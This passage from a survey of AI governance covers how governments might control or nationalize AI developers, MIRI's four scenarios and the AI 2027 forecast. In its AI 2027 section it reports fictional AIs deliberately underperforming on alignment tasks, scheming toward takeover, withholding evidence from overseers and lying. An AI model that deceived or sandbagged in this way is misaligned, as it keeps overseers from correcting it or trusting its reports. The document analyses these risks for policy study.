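Cheng and Katzke meant the paper to start a three-part program. They would first describe the levers in detail, in a report due the following quarter, and examine which were legal, what side effects they would have and when the government was likely to use them. They would then write scenarios on wider questions, such as whether Western countries would form an AI alliance similar to NATO. Finally, they would study how safety work could fit in with government control and keep the military and its contractors from gaining too much power.

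The detailed report does not appear to have come out. Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists the original paper but not the report, and neither do Cheng's later posts include it. By March 2025, when the review was published, the think tank's largest project was on the economics of AGI. The review says that researchers at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, had used the original paper. But anyone who uses it still has to work out which of the many possible policy packages are legal and likely.

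Convergence published related work on the other two parts. Katzke and Futerman's paper on the dangers of a race covers some of the international questions. *Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, from November 2024, recommends safety projects that also serve the government's interests, such as better tracking of AI chips, which would reduce smuggling to China and help the government build the capacity to oversee AI. It suggests that the Department of Defense could become an important ally because Republicans are less likely to cut its budget than those of civilian agencies. It also says that treaties purely about AI safety are unlikely to succeed under President Trump.

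This is sensible advice for someone protecting model weights, which the Pentagon also wants to keep from China. It is less useful to someone who wants to limit how the Pentagon itself uses AI. If safety organizations took on only projects the government already liked, they would neglect the danger of concentrated power that the program was supposed to address.

### Would an alarmed government stop short of ownership?

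Cheng and Katzke think the government will turn to total nationalization only as a last resort, partly because officials would expect it to slow innovation. American governments have relied more on private business since the 1980s, and many policymakers believe competition produced the country's lead in AI.

The practical obstacles are also large. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when the paper came out, and they had built AI into the rest of their businesses. Taking only their AI divisions would still ruin the companies' plans, crash their share prices and provoke lawsuits. Cheng and Katzke add that the government has little need for such a takeover if it can protect national security through other levers.

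A critic replied that these arguments treat AI as an ordinary technology. The critic argued that a government that believed superintelligence would decide the future of civilization would find a way around the legal and economic problems, either by nationalizing the companies or by controlling them so completely that the difference would hardly matter.

Cheng answered that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. It could direct how AI is used in cyber operations and weapons, and keep the technology from China, while leaving most commercial products alone. He isn't sure what ownership would add in that case, though he accepts that a government that was motivated enough might still choose it.

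Ownership would give the government more power over a company that resisted, because an owner can replace the management, whereas a private company can challenge government orders in court. This is a reason for officials to want ownership and for people worried about abuse of power to oppose it. Cheng's answer works best against the claim that the government will need to own AI companies, and less well against the claim that government control could become almost complete, since a company that keeps its shareholders may still lose control of every decision that matters for safety.

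The two sides disagree about how likely an alarmed government would be to nationalize a frontier developer, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose both think there is a 50 percent chance that the government becomes extremely alarmed about superintelligence by 2030, and that it won't nationalize a developer otherwise. The overall probability of nationalization is then 10 percent if an alarmed government would do it in 20 percent of cases, and 35 percent if it would do it in 70 percent of cases. The size of companies and the habits of American politics today provide little evidence about whether 20 or 70 percent is closer, because both estimates concern what officials would do once they were alarmed.

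Cheng also argued that politicians would need time to become that alarmed. Even if total nationalization eventually came, he thought government involvement would probably grow over two to five years, during which officials would try many of the weaker levers. Whether those levers worked would help determine how far the government went. Since the paper was published in August 2024, that period would end between August 2026 and August 2029. Those dates overlap with Aschenbrenner's dates for his project, so the weaker levers could lead to it. Cheng's argument would fail if AI improved so suddenly that officials had only months to respond.

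Nationalization could also become easier. The government could take over OpenAI or Anthropic without breaking up a larger technology company like Google, because neither is a division of one. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose nationalizing both if investors lose faith in them. They want AI models to serve democratic values instead of corporate profits, and see precedents in American support for space and telecommunications technology. This is a recommendation, not a forecast, but it shows that nationalization could begin with a financial collapse instead of a security crisis. Cheng and Katzke also note that the US government has taken over large companies to protect the economy. A company that investors had abandoned would be cheaper to buy, and its shareholders might welcome the offer.

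### Control without a formal order

Officials may also be able to gain control just by asking for it. Some people who work on AI alignment imagine two officials visiting each leading company to say that their bosses would like to follow its progress toward AGI. The officials add that the visit is unofficial and that everyone would surely prefer to keep Congress and the president out of it.

The company has good reason to cooperate, because refusing might lead to legal trouble. Several branches of government could claim a legitimate interest in AGI, and American export laws already restrict technology with military uses. Once the officials were getting regular briefings, they could ask for more influence as AGI came closer. They might take formal control only at the end, or never need to. This route would be much faster than passing a nationalization law, which makes it more plausible if AGI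 arrives soon.

The argument assumes that some officials will take AGI seriously before most politicians do. That is believable, since people in defense and intelligence are employed to look for threats early. The legal threat is less certain, because export controls don't obviously entitle officials to supervise how a company develops technology at home. Still, a company might comply rather than go to court, especially if it hoped for government contracts.

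There is some evidence of informal pressure. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 article in the Cairo Review, cites reports that several AI executives think the government expects early access to their advanced models, whether or not any rule requires it. Such influence is hard to identify from outside. When OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, to its board in 2024, Cheng wondered how far the company was preparing to work with the government on cybersecurity. OpenAI may simply have wanted his expertise.

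Informal control would make some signposts, such as new laws, much less useful, because a planner waiting for one could miss the moment when officials began to influence which models a company trained. Courts and journalists would struggle to challenge unwritten requests. If officials used their influence to keep the number of AGI projects small, reckless developers would have fewer chances to cause a disaster. But those officials would gain a great deal of power without public scrutiny, and rival governments might race harder if they found out.

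### Control in stages

Cheng and Katzke don't say in what order the government would use its levers. The Cairo Review proposes an order for the United States, with three stages before a possible takeover:

1. Visibility: companies report large training runs and security incidents, disclose their computing clusters, and let the government evaluate their models.
2. Conditional permission: the government gets access to important training runs and a say over dangerous capabilities. It may limit some models to trusted users and restrict the release of model weights.
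3. Operational integration: companies develop classified systems, come to depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and set aside capacity for the government. In return, they may get priority for chips and electricity.
4. Seizure: the government takes over a company, but only if the earlier stages have failed or a crisis leaves officials unwilling to wait.

The article argues that soft nationalization had already begun by June 2026, but that formal nationalization was not close. A takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability and the Constitution that nobody could settle quickly. It therefore predicts that frontier developers will end up like defense contractors, with private owners, staff with security clearances and a duty to put the government first in a crisis. Like Cheng and Katzke, it makes an exception for extreme circumstances, such as a sudden leap in AI capabilities.

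The stages are useful as a checklist, but events haven't strictly followed their order. According to the same article, Anthropic's models were already in use in classified government systems while officials were still improvising a way to decide on releases. Part of operational integration therefore came before conditional permission. A military agency can buy a model without waiting for another part of government to set up a licensing system, so a safety team would be wrong to conclude from the lack of a licensing law that military integration was far away.

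The article also gives an unusually large role to cloud companies, which rent computing power to AI developers. These companies can notice how customers use a model and warn officials, as Amazon reportedly did before the government restricted an Anthropic model in June 2026. A government that worked closely with a few of them could influence many AI developers at once.

Control also has a drawback for the United States. If officials can suddenly delay or restrict an American model, foreign customers may prefer open-weight Chinese models, which they can download and run themselves. Tighter control over American companies could leave more of the world's AI use outside American control.

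The article names four triggers that could push the United States to operational integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example by finding unknown software flaws or making biological engineering much easier.
- The government loses visibility because it learns of a major training run too late or can't evaluate the result independently.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models for tasks such as cyber operations or warning of an attack, and demands guaranteed access and the power to overrule the developer.
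- A geopolitical shock makes the American lead look unsafe, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival has combined frontier AI with its weapons.

Two of these four triggers appear in Cheng and Katzke's scenarios, where the drone swarms are a geopolitical shock and the virus technique crosses a danger threshold. Their scenario about departing researchers doesn't closely match any of the four, so the list is probably incomplete.

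Some of the triggers would make better signposts than others. A developer that withholds a model because of its dangers may well announce the decision. A loss of visibility is much harder to detect from outside, since a training run that surprised the government would probably surprise everyone else too. Military dependence grows slowly, and outsiders can follow only the part that appears in public contracts and budgets. It also leaves the least room for a late response, because once the military relies on a model to warn of an attack, switching it off to investigate a fault becomes dangerous. Safety teams therefore need to get their tests into the contract before the military relies on the model.

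## Four scenarios as the frame of a research agenda

Cheng and Katzke describe how one government could take control of its country's AI companies, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also covers what governments might do to each other. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher wrote this research agenda in May 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI began with technical work on alignment and turned toward policy in 2023. The agenda sorts about 400 research questions under four scenarios: a coordinated global halt to dangerous AI development, a US National Project, private development under light-touch regulation, and a standoff in which great powers threaten to sabotage each other's AI.

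Barnett and Scher expect companies to build superintelligence soon, perhaps in the 2020s or 2030s, without knowing how to control it. They consider human extinction the default result, so they favor a halt and call the other three scenarios reckless.

### Judging a scenario without predicting it

For each scenario, Barnett and Scher ask what would have to be true for it to work, what is likely to go wrong, whether moving to another scenario would help, and what a successful ending would look like. They give no probabilities, but they would drop a scenario they thought very unlikely. They agree that a halt is politically out of reach today, but they give it most of their attention because they think work on it could reduce the risk most.

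They also rate each scenario on four risks. One of these, "bad lock-in," is a harmful order that becomes permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

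The halt rates at least as well as every other scenario on all four risks. But the ratings are the two researchers' own judgments, and they apply to a halt that works. The difficulty of achieving a working halt appears only in a separate list of drawbacks. A government that sought a halt but got a treaty that several countries ignored would face quite different risks.

### A halt, and the switch that makes it possible

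In the halt scenario, governments jointly forbid dangerous AI development and use, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher distinguish the halt from the Off Switch, their term for the laws, institutions and technical means that would let governments order a halt. Governments could build the Off Switch without agreeing to use it.

A halt could begin with an emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developer. Governments would deal with the emergency, then pause development for months or years while they prepared a longer moratorium. If the United States had a large lead, it could pause alone and use the time to negotiate with China. Otherwise both countries would have to stop at once. The moratorium would end when researchers had good reason to be confident that development could resume without a catastrophe.

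All this requires leaders who believe the danger is real, which Barnett and Scher consider the hardest condition to meet. It also requires governments to find and monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips. The halt could fail if better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, or if a new government abandons the agreement. Whoever controls the chips could also abuse that power.

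Their questions include:

- If the president wanted to halt AI development tomorrow, could he legally do it?
- What is the smallest useful version of the switch, perhaps one that works only inside the United States?
- How many AI chips could governments not locate quickly?

The legal question is cheap to study now, and the answer would interest people who never want a halt.

### Why study a project they oppose

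In the US National Project scenario, the government takes increasingly direct control of AI development. It might merge the companies, back one of them, or choose a looser arrangement. It tries to keep powerful AI away from adversaries and builds superintelligence before anyone else. It then uses this to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead too large for any other country to challenge, and shuts down rival projects.

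Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, in roughly the order they would arise:

1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or hostile states get hold of dangerous AI.
3. The race leads to war or sabotage.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
5. The project builds an AI system that escapes human control.
6. Superintelligence doesn't give a decisive advantage, for example because it can't prevent nuclear retaliation.
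7. Leaders use the system to seize power, or the project doesn't dare to use it for fear of such abuse.

The project has to avoid all seven. Even if it had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each one, given that it had avoided those before, its overall chance of success would be below 50 percent.

Barnett and Scher still study the project because they think the government may well attempt it, and they want it to be slightly less dangerous if that happens. Much of the work would also help with a halt, because a government needs to protect model weights, control chip exports and know what rivals can do whether it wants to win a race or stop one. One risk is that advice on keeping the American lead also helps people who want to race. But if the project is likely anyway, refusing to study it would leave its design to people who worry less about safety.

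The agenda leaves most of the project's internal design open and concentrates on what its leaders would need to know:

- How can the United States measure its lead, when a Chinese developer could make a model deliberately do badly on tests?
- Which safety research should the project give to AI systems once they can do such work?
- How would the project discover that its own strategy was too dangerous?

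For the last of these, Barnett and Scher suggest looking at easier problems. If developers can't stop users from tricking a model into breaking its rules, they will probably also fail to give it more complicated safety properties.

### Private development with a light touch

In this scenario, the government buys AI and may require better security or regulate competition, but chief executives and company boards still direct development. Barnett and Scher considered this close to the situation in 2025. The scenario's main advantage is that it would alarm China less than a military project would.

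Barnett and Scher don't think the Light-Touch scenario can last. Foreign spies could steal the models, competition would push companies to take risks, and companies might publish models that help terrorists make biological weapons. They describe three ways the scenario could still end well. American companies could gain the decisive advantage that the National Project seeks, defensive technology could protect everyone from dangerous AI, or the United States and China could monitor each other while both continued development. All three require alignment to be fairly easy. Barnett and Scher also doubt that defensive technology would be enough, because a biological weapon is easier to make than to defend against.

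The research questions are mostly about cheap improvements and about when the scenario will end:

- What would make companies tell the government that their own systems look dangerous?
- Could officials reduce racing between companies, for instance by allocating chips centrally?
- Which capabilities will the government want to control alone, and when will companies develop them?

The agenda has no separate scenario for soft nationalization. Barnett and Scher say that many of their questions about the National Project also apply to weaker government involvement, but this groups together arrangements as different as a power to veto releases and a right to inspect models.

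### A standoff kept by threats of sabotage

In the remaining scenario, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage AI projects they consider dangerous, so both keep their AI below some level of capability. Each government needs to see what the other's AI companies are doing, be able to disrupt them, and keep its own companies from provoking an attack, but neither has to own its companies.

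In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not calling for attacks. A country would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centers and eventually wider hostilities. Starting small would give the other side a chance to back down. Katzke and Futerman see the danger of such attacks as a reason not to start an American project, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat could discourage both countries from starting one.

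Barnett and Scher add that detection and sabotage must together take less time than the "breakout time", which is how long a country needs to develop dangerous AI once it starts in earnest. Security must also be good enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but poor enough for a rival government to spy on the project and damage it. They ask how long repeated sabotage could work before defenders closed every route, and what the acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

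MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that the two sides would lack a usable red line, an act that one side forbids and can detect. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems improve AI without people. But such research might lead to a decisive weapon before a rival could respond. A country could also approach the line gradually, so that no single step clearly justified an attack. Inspections would help, but a country might admit inspectors only under threat, and the threat would work only if its rival could already see what the country was doing.

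Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. If talks failed, a minor act of sabotage would itself show the other side that it had crossed a line.

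This answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about detection. Automated research inside a data center could look like ordinary work, so it could be much harder to notice than a power grid failure. Suppose spies need six weeks to detect the research and leaders need four more to agree on sabotage. The sabotage would come in time if superintelligence were six months away, but not if it were three weeks away.

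MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a damaged model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined rival might carry on, but they hope the delay would give countries some years to set up inspections. The delay is valuable only if countries use it for that purpose. *Refining MAIM* recommends earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. These limits would be easier to monitor but would also hold back some useful AI.

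The standoff could become more dangerous as defenses improve. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became highly resistant to hackers and other saboteurs, only the threat of missile attacks would remain. A government that improved security at its AI companies to stop theft could therefore push its rival toward more violent options.

### Moves from one scenario to another

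The world could also pass from one scenario to another. Barnett and Scher draw the scenarios as a tree that leaves out every path ending in catastrophe, so it shows which moves they think are possible but not how likely those moves are to succeed.

Light-touch development could turn into a National Project if officials decided they alone should control some new capability. It could turn into a halt if a smaller disaster frightened leaders in time, or if the companies themselves asked for a halt. Either light-touch development or a National Project could lead to a standoff once rivals felt threatened and found they could respond.

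A standoff could become a halt. Countries that feared a mistaken attack might let each other monitor their data centers, much as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could also dismantle some data centers to lengthen the breakout time, as countries destroyed existing warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. With enough monitoring and fewer chips, the standoff would closely resemble the Off Switch. An agreement to halt could also collapse back into threats if one side caught the other cheating.

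The most surprising transition is from a National Project to a halt. The project might find that its strategy was too dangerous, stop, and assign its staff to develop ways to verify that other countries had stopped too. If it had already merged the American developers, fewer would need to be shut down. Barnett and Scher want the project's planners to settle in advance who could decide to halt and what would persuade leaders to give up their power.

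Leaders appointed to win a race would probably resist a halt, and China would have little reason to believe the project had really stopped. An American project with a decisive advantage could instead force everyone else to halt, but Barnett and Scher prefer an agreement because a forced halt would leave one country with enormous power over the rest.

### How governments could lose the option

Every move toward a halt requires that governments can still enforce one. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett assumes they would do this by forbidding training above a set amount of computing power, gathering AI chips in monitored data centers, and restricting research that would make the limit useless. Training is the best place to intervene because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

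He identifies 15 developments that could defeat such a system and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | More efficient training methods; new kinds of AI, or models that become dangerous when they run for longer; the training of a catastrophically dangerous model; the release of one; the release of AI that can survive and spread by itself |
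| Difficult | Existing chips that governments can't find; chip production they can't track; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; a society that depends on AI; geopolitical change, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to fool chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; states that refuse inspections; a lack of will to punish violations |

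Estimates of how fast training becomes more efficient vary widely. According to Barnett, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, about 400 could train it in the same time after five years at the slow rate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the fast rate. Governments therefore can't yet tell whether a limit on training would work for many years or become useless within a year or two.

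Deleting a dangerous model after training doesn't restore the earlier situation. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government couldn't prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy, even if it had. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can do enough AI research to help create a directly harmful one.

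Automating AI research makes it much harder to move from a National Project to a halt. Such a project would probably try to automate this research early, as its route to superintelligence. By the time its leaders saw convincing evidence of danger, they might already have a model whose deletion nobody could verify. They would have to stop before reaching one of their main goals.

Barnett recommends that governments act now in five areas:

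- Track AI chips. New chips should work only if they securely report their location, and small buyers should mostly rent computing power instead of owning chips.
- Keep chip production concentrated in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
- Develop monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use and withstand attacks by a state.
- Track what AI systems can do, through compulsory reports, protection for whistleblowers and perhaps permanent inspectors.
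- Begin diplomacy with China, for example by exchanging the locations of major data centers.

Barnett's claim that such steps have few downsides is believable for diplomacy and whistleblower protection, but less so for chips. If small buyers had to rent chips instead of buying them, universities and startups would depend more on a few large cloud companies. Barnett also notes that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand, so preparing for restraint could encourage some of the hoarding that makes restraint difficult.

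### What is left without the premise of extinction

Many readers will not accept that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Barnett and Scher argue that these readers should still want an Off Switch because it would help against terrorism and other threats to national security. Even without the column for loss of control, the halt has the best ratings in their table, though other scenarios tie with it in some columns.

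That result is less persuasive than it looks because the table doesn't rate the benefits a halt would delay. A reader who expects AI to remain controllable will see decades without better AI as a much greater loss, and will have more reason to care who builds superintelligence first. Barnett and Scher say that an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one because neither country could control the superintelligence it built. If the winner could control it, the case for a National Project would be stronger, although the risks of war and abuse of power would remain.

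The long moratorium and broad limits on AI research therefore depend heavily on the premise, but other parts of the agenda don't. Even if the worst realistic outcome is a major cyberattack, governments need to protect model weights, plan for AI emergencies and understand what rival countries can do. Barnett similarly argues that a government that wants to slow AI or require certain safety methods needs largely the same monitoring equipment as one that wants to stop it. He accepts that the equipment is less useful to a government that would rather rely on lawsuits or companies' own safety reports.

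A skeptic can judge Barnett's measures by comparing their cost with the damage they might prevent. Suppose that being unable to restrain AI in an emergency would do 50 times as much damage as the measures cost, and that the measures have a 50 percent chance of preventing this damage. They are worth taking if the chance of such an emergency is above 4 percent. If they also create a 1 percent chance that a government abuses its new powers and does as much damage as the emergency would, the threshold rises to 6 percent. Whistleblower protection adds little to the danger of abuse, while control over who may own chips could add a lot, so a skeptic can reasonably support some of the measures and reject others.

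## AI 2027: a dated story of growing state control

Barnett and Scher's four scenarios have no dates, so they don't show how quickly a government might move from one kind of control to the next. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts a date on every step. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. AI systems take over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence arrives by about the end of that year. The US government begins as OpenBrain's customer and, in one of the two endings, merges the country's leading AI developers.

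Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, used to work at OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### How the team wrote it

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They threw the draft away and started again several times. They also used about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, according to the web edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*.

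For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Extending trends works less well from 2027, when AI in the scenario speeds up its own development, and AI 2027 estimates that events that year could unfold up to five times faster or slower. Nearly all of the American government's actions in the scenario take place in this less certain period.

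In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that for large questions such as government involvement, he and his co-authors tried to write what they thought most likely, then added details that they knew were individually unlikely. A story that picks the most likely event each month will be too calm, because it will never include a shock with a 3 percent chance each month, even though the chance of at least one such shock in 30 months is 60 percent. Lifland thinks they probably included too few shocks. This affects the government's role in the story because shocks often push a state to take more control, and no AI system causes a disaster before the decisive vote.

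The year in the title is also less firm than it looks. It was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate when he and his coauthors began, but his estimate had moved later by the time they published. They kept 2027 because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and they still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

### From customer to overseer

In the story, China's leader fears falling behind and begins to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. Chinese AI companies share their methods, and the best researchers will eventually move to a secure site at a nuclear power plant. The United States does nothing comparable for more than a year.

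In late 2026, the Pentagon hires OpenBrain for cyber operations, data analysis and research. (In AI Futures Project's web edition, the Pentagon expands its contracting with the company.) It uses a flexible contract outside the usual purchasing rules, with the DX priority rating that the U.S.-China Commission recommended for AI. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say they aren't at all confident about this form of contract and chose one to be specific. OpenBrain still makes every decision about its models.

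In February 2027, OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. The company volunteers this because it thinks only the executive branch could stop it, since Congress and the courts are too slow. A staff memo gives the president options up to full nationalization. His advisers, who are technology executives, warn that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". He takes their advice and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's government contract.

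Chinese spies then steal Agent-2's weights. The White House places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and the president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage. By May, the contract requires security clearances for everyone who works on the models. The government staff are there to prevent theft, and OpenBrain still decides what to train.

OpenBrain also keeps the power to decide which models to release. In July, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of the company's newest model, is frighteningly good at helping amateurs design biological weapons. OpenBrain releases it anyway, since users can't easily get around its safeguards. Rival companies want regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president protects the company.

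In August, officials realize that AI systems do most AI research. They tighten chip export controls, order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and wiretap its employees. The White House also plans to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from the trailing companies and give them to OpenBrain if the American lead is threatened. Other officials prepare for missile strikes on Chinese data centers and for an AI system that escapes human control. All these plans would need the president's approval.

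The largest change comes in October, when a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo with evidence that a newer model, Agent-4, is working against OpenBrain. Officials, who already worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, amend the same Pentagon contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The committee has the final say on whether OpenBrain continues to use Agent-4. Officials also consider replacing the chief executive, but give up after staff protest.

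A single contract therefore takes the government from buying a service to sharing control of the company. Congress issues subpoenas but passes no law creating this control. The government gets it easily through the contract because OpenBrain wants to please the White House. The story gives little idea of what officials would do if a company refused the new terms.

### Two votes apart

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but in opposite directions, so two members' votes decide which ending follows. Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they considered more plausible, and then wrote a more hopeful one from the same starting point.

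In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 shows the committee evidence that builds trust and withholds evidence that would make it stop. In November 2027, China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders tell the president that they are winning, and he refuses. By mid-2028, people still have to approve major decisions, but they almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations. The government has far more control over OpenBrain than in 2026, but it depends on Agent-5 for the information it would need to use that control. In 2030, a successor system kills nearly everyone.

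In the slowdown ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, and OpenBrain soon shuts it down. The company returns to an older model and so loses its lead over China. To restore that lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act in November to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 percent.

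Kokotajlo and his co-authors call this a form of soft nationalization, though the result is closer to Aschenbrenner's single project. They also explain why the companies would merge, which Aschenbrenner did not. The rival executives accept token payments and don't sue, in return for a share of power in the merged project. The law alone would probably not be enough, since it no longer includes a power to seize equipment, and the story's White House expects serious legal trouble if the executives resist. The shareholders of five large companies seem unlikely to accept token payments too, since they get no seats on the committee.

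The enlarged committee has five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. All of them must approve any change to the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Each member can read the others' conversations with the AI, which makes it harder for members to use the AI to plot. Still, at most 20 people control a superintelligence. They also decide how much AI advice each candidate gets in the 2028 election, and the public knows little about the committee.

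This ending turns out well for most people, but AI 2027 doesn't recommend it as a plan. Lifland agreed in the AXRP interview that humanity gets luckier than it should in this ending, because a slowdown of a few months happens to be enough to solve alignment. The team tried for a while to write a good ending with a longer slowdown, but couldn't make the international politics seem realistic.

### Which safety findings reach the people in charge

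In January 2027, about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials know what Agent-2 can do. Only 10 of the employees work on alignment, and only five of the officials come from the US AI Safety Institute. OpenBrain does not tell the institute's British counterpart. It had promised to share models with the British institute before deployment, but defined deployment as release outside the company. Anyone who negotiates a testing agreement today could avoid this problem by defining deployment to include internal use.

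Under the clearance rule in May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety because it fears they will leak information. As a result, some of the people best able to interpret the evidence against Agent-4 are gone when that evidence appears in September.

The evidence against Agent-4 then reaches the government slowly. Adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, which suggests that it was deliberately doing them badly. Tools that examine its internal workings also show it processing ideas about deception and takeover when its tasks don't call for them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the company's leaders consider the evidence circumstantial. Government representatives on the new committee hear the researchers' case only in October, after the leak. By then OpenBrain makes about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every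 week, so a month's delay allows roughly four years of progress. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed rules, which would have staff report dangerous findings upward at fixed points, are meant to address this kind of delay.

After a vote to continue, safety staff have very little time left. They keep writing urgent memos, which the company ignores. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

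After a vote to slow down, OpenBrain quickly brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and hundreds more join by January 2028. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies tell contradictory lies. This is the first evidence strong enough to convince the company's leaders, but the researchers can get it only because the committee, acting on weaker evidence, has already cut off the copies' shared memory.

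A safety team that takes this story seriously could work on getting companies and officials to agree in advance on what evidence would justify a temporary stop. Outside researchers could also seek security clearances early, since there would be little time to vet them in a crisis.

The new alignment team also makes OpenBrain's next model reason in plain English, so that people can check its thinking. This also helps prevent abuse of power, because it is harder for a few insiders to make the model secretly loyal to them.

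### The authors' own grading

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published by Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in February 2026, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the story's pace. They averaged the 15 predictions by category because seven of them concern computing power. The individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent.

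Some of AI 2027's forecasts were far off. It predicted that the best AI system would score 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the actual best was 74.5 percent. Its forecast for OpenAI's revenue was closer, with actual revenue reaching about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The grading covers only 2025, before the American government does anything important in the story, so it doesn't assess the political predictions. The best evidence of the team's political judgment is a similar scenario Kokotajlo published in August 2021, which correctly predicted sweeping American controls on AI chip exports, though that is only one success.

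One of the graded predictions does affect the government's role. In the story, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo now think the leading American companies are at most two months apart. If rivals were nearly as good, a president would find it harder to justify giving their computing power to one company. Overseeing only that company would also leave out others that were just as dangerous.

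The slower pace also shifts the story's events relative to the presidential election calendar, a problem the grading doesn't address. The committee votes in October 2027, 30 months after publication. At 65 percent of the story's pace, those 30 months become about 46, which moves the vote to February 2029, just after a new president takes office. At 75 percent, the vote moves to around August 2028, in the middle of the election campaign. The political story would need rewriting for either date.

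### Does the detail mislead readers?

The main criticism of *AI 2027* is that vivid detail makes a long chain of events seem likelier than it is. Readers can picture the committee and its 6–4 vote, and may forget that every added detail lowers the probability of the whole story. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in the scenario. If the government's part had a 30 percent chance of being roughly right (an invented number) and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 3 to 6 percent.

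Lifland and his co-authors know about this risk. He says a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument, which is one reason they wrote one. They added the second ending partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. In November 2025, they added a note to the web edition saying that they don't know when AI will reach human level, evidently because they thought some readers had taken the date too literally.

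They reply that concrete claims expose errors that vague ones hide. For example, they failed to write a realistic ending with a longer slowdown, and they found the problem only when they tried to work out the details. Dated claims also let critics make specific predictions of their own. The skeptical *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If that is right, most of the events that push the story's government to act won't have happened.

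This reply works best for numbers such as test scores and revenue. It works less well for alignment, because, as a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected, nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The political claims fall in between. Journalists would probably notice a merger of six AI companies, but a clause in a defense contract could stay secret for years. The team published separate forecasts on computing power, timelines, the speed of AI progress, AI goals and security, but none on what the government would do. If no oversight committee ever appears, readers won't know how unlikely the team thought that outcome was.

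## Games and exercises with government roles

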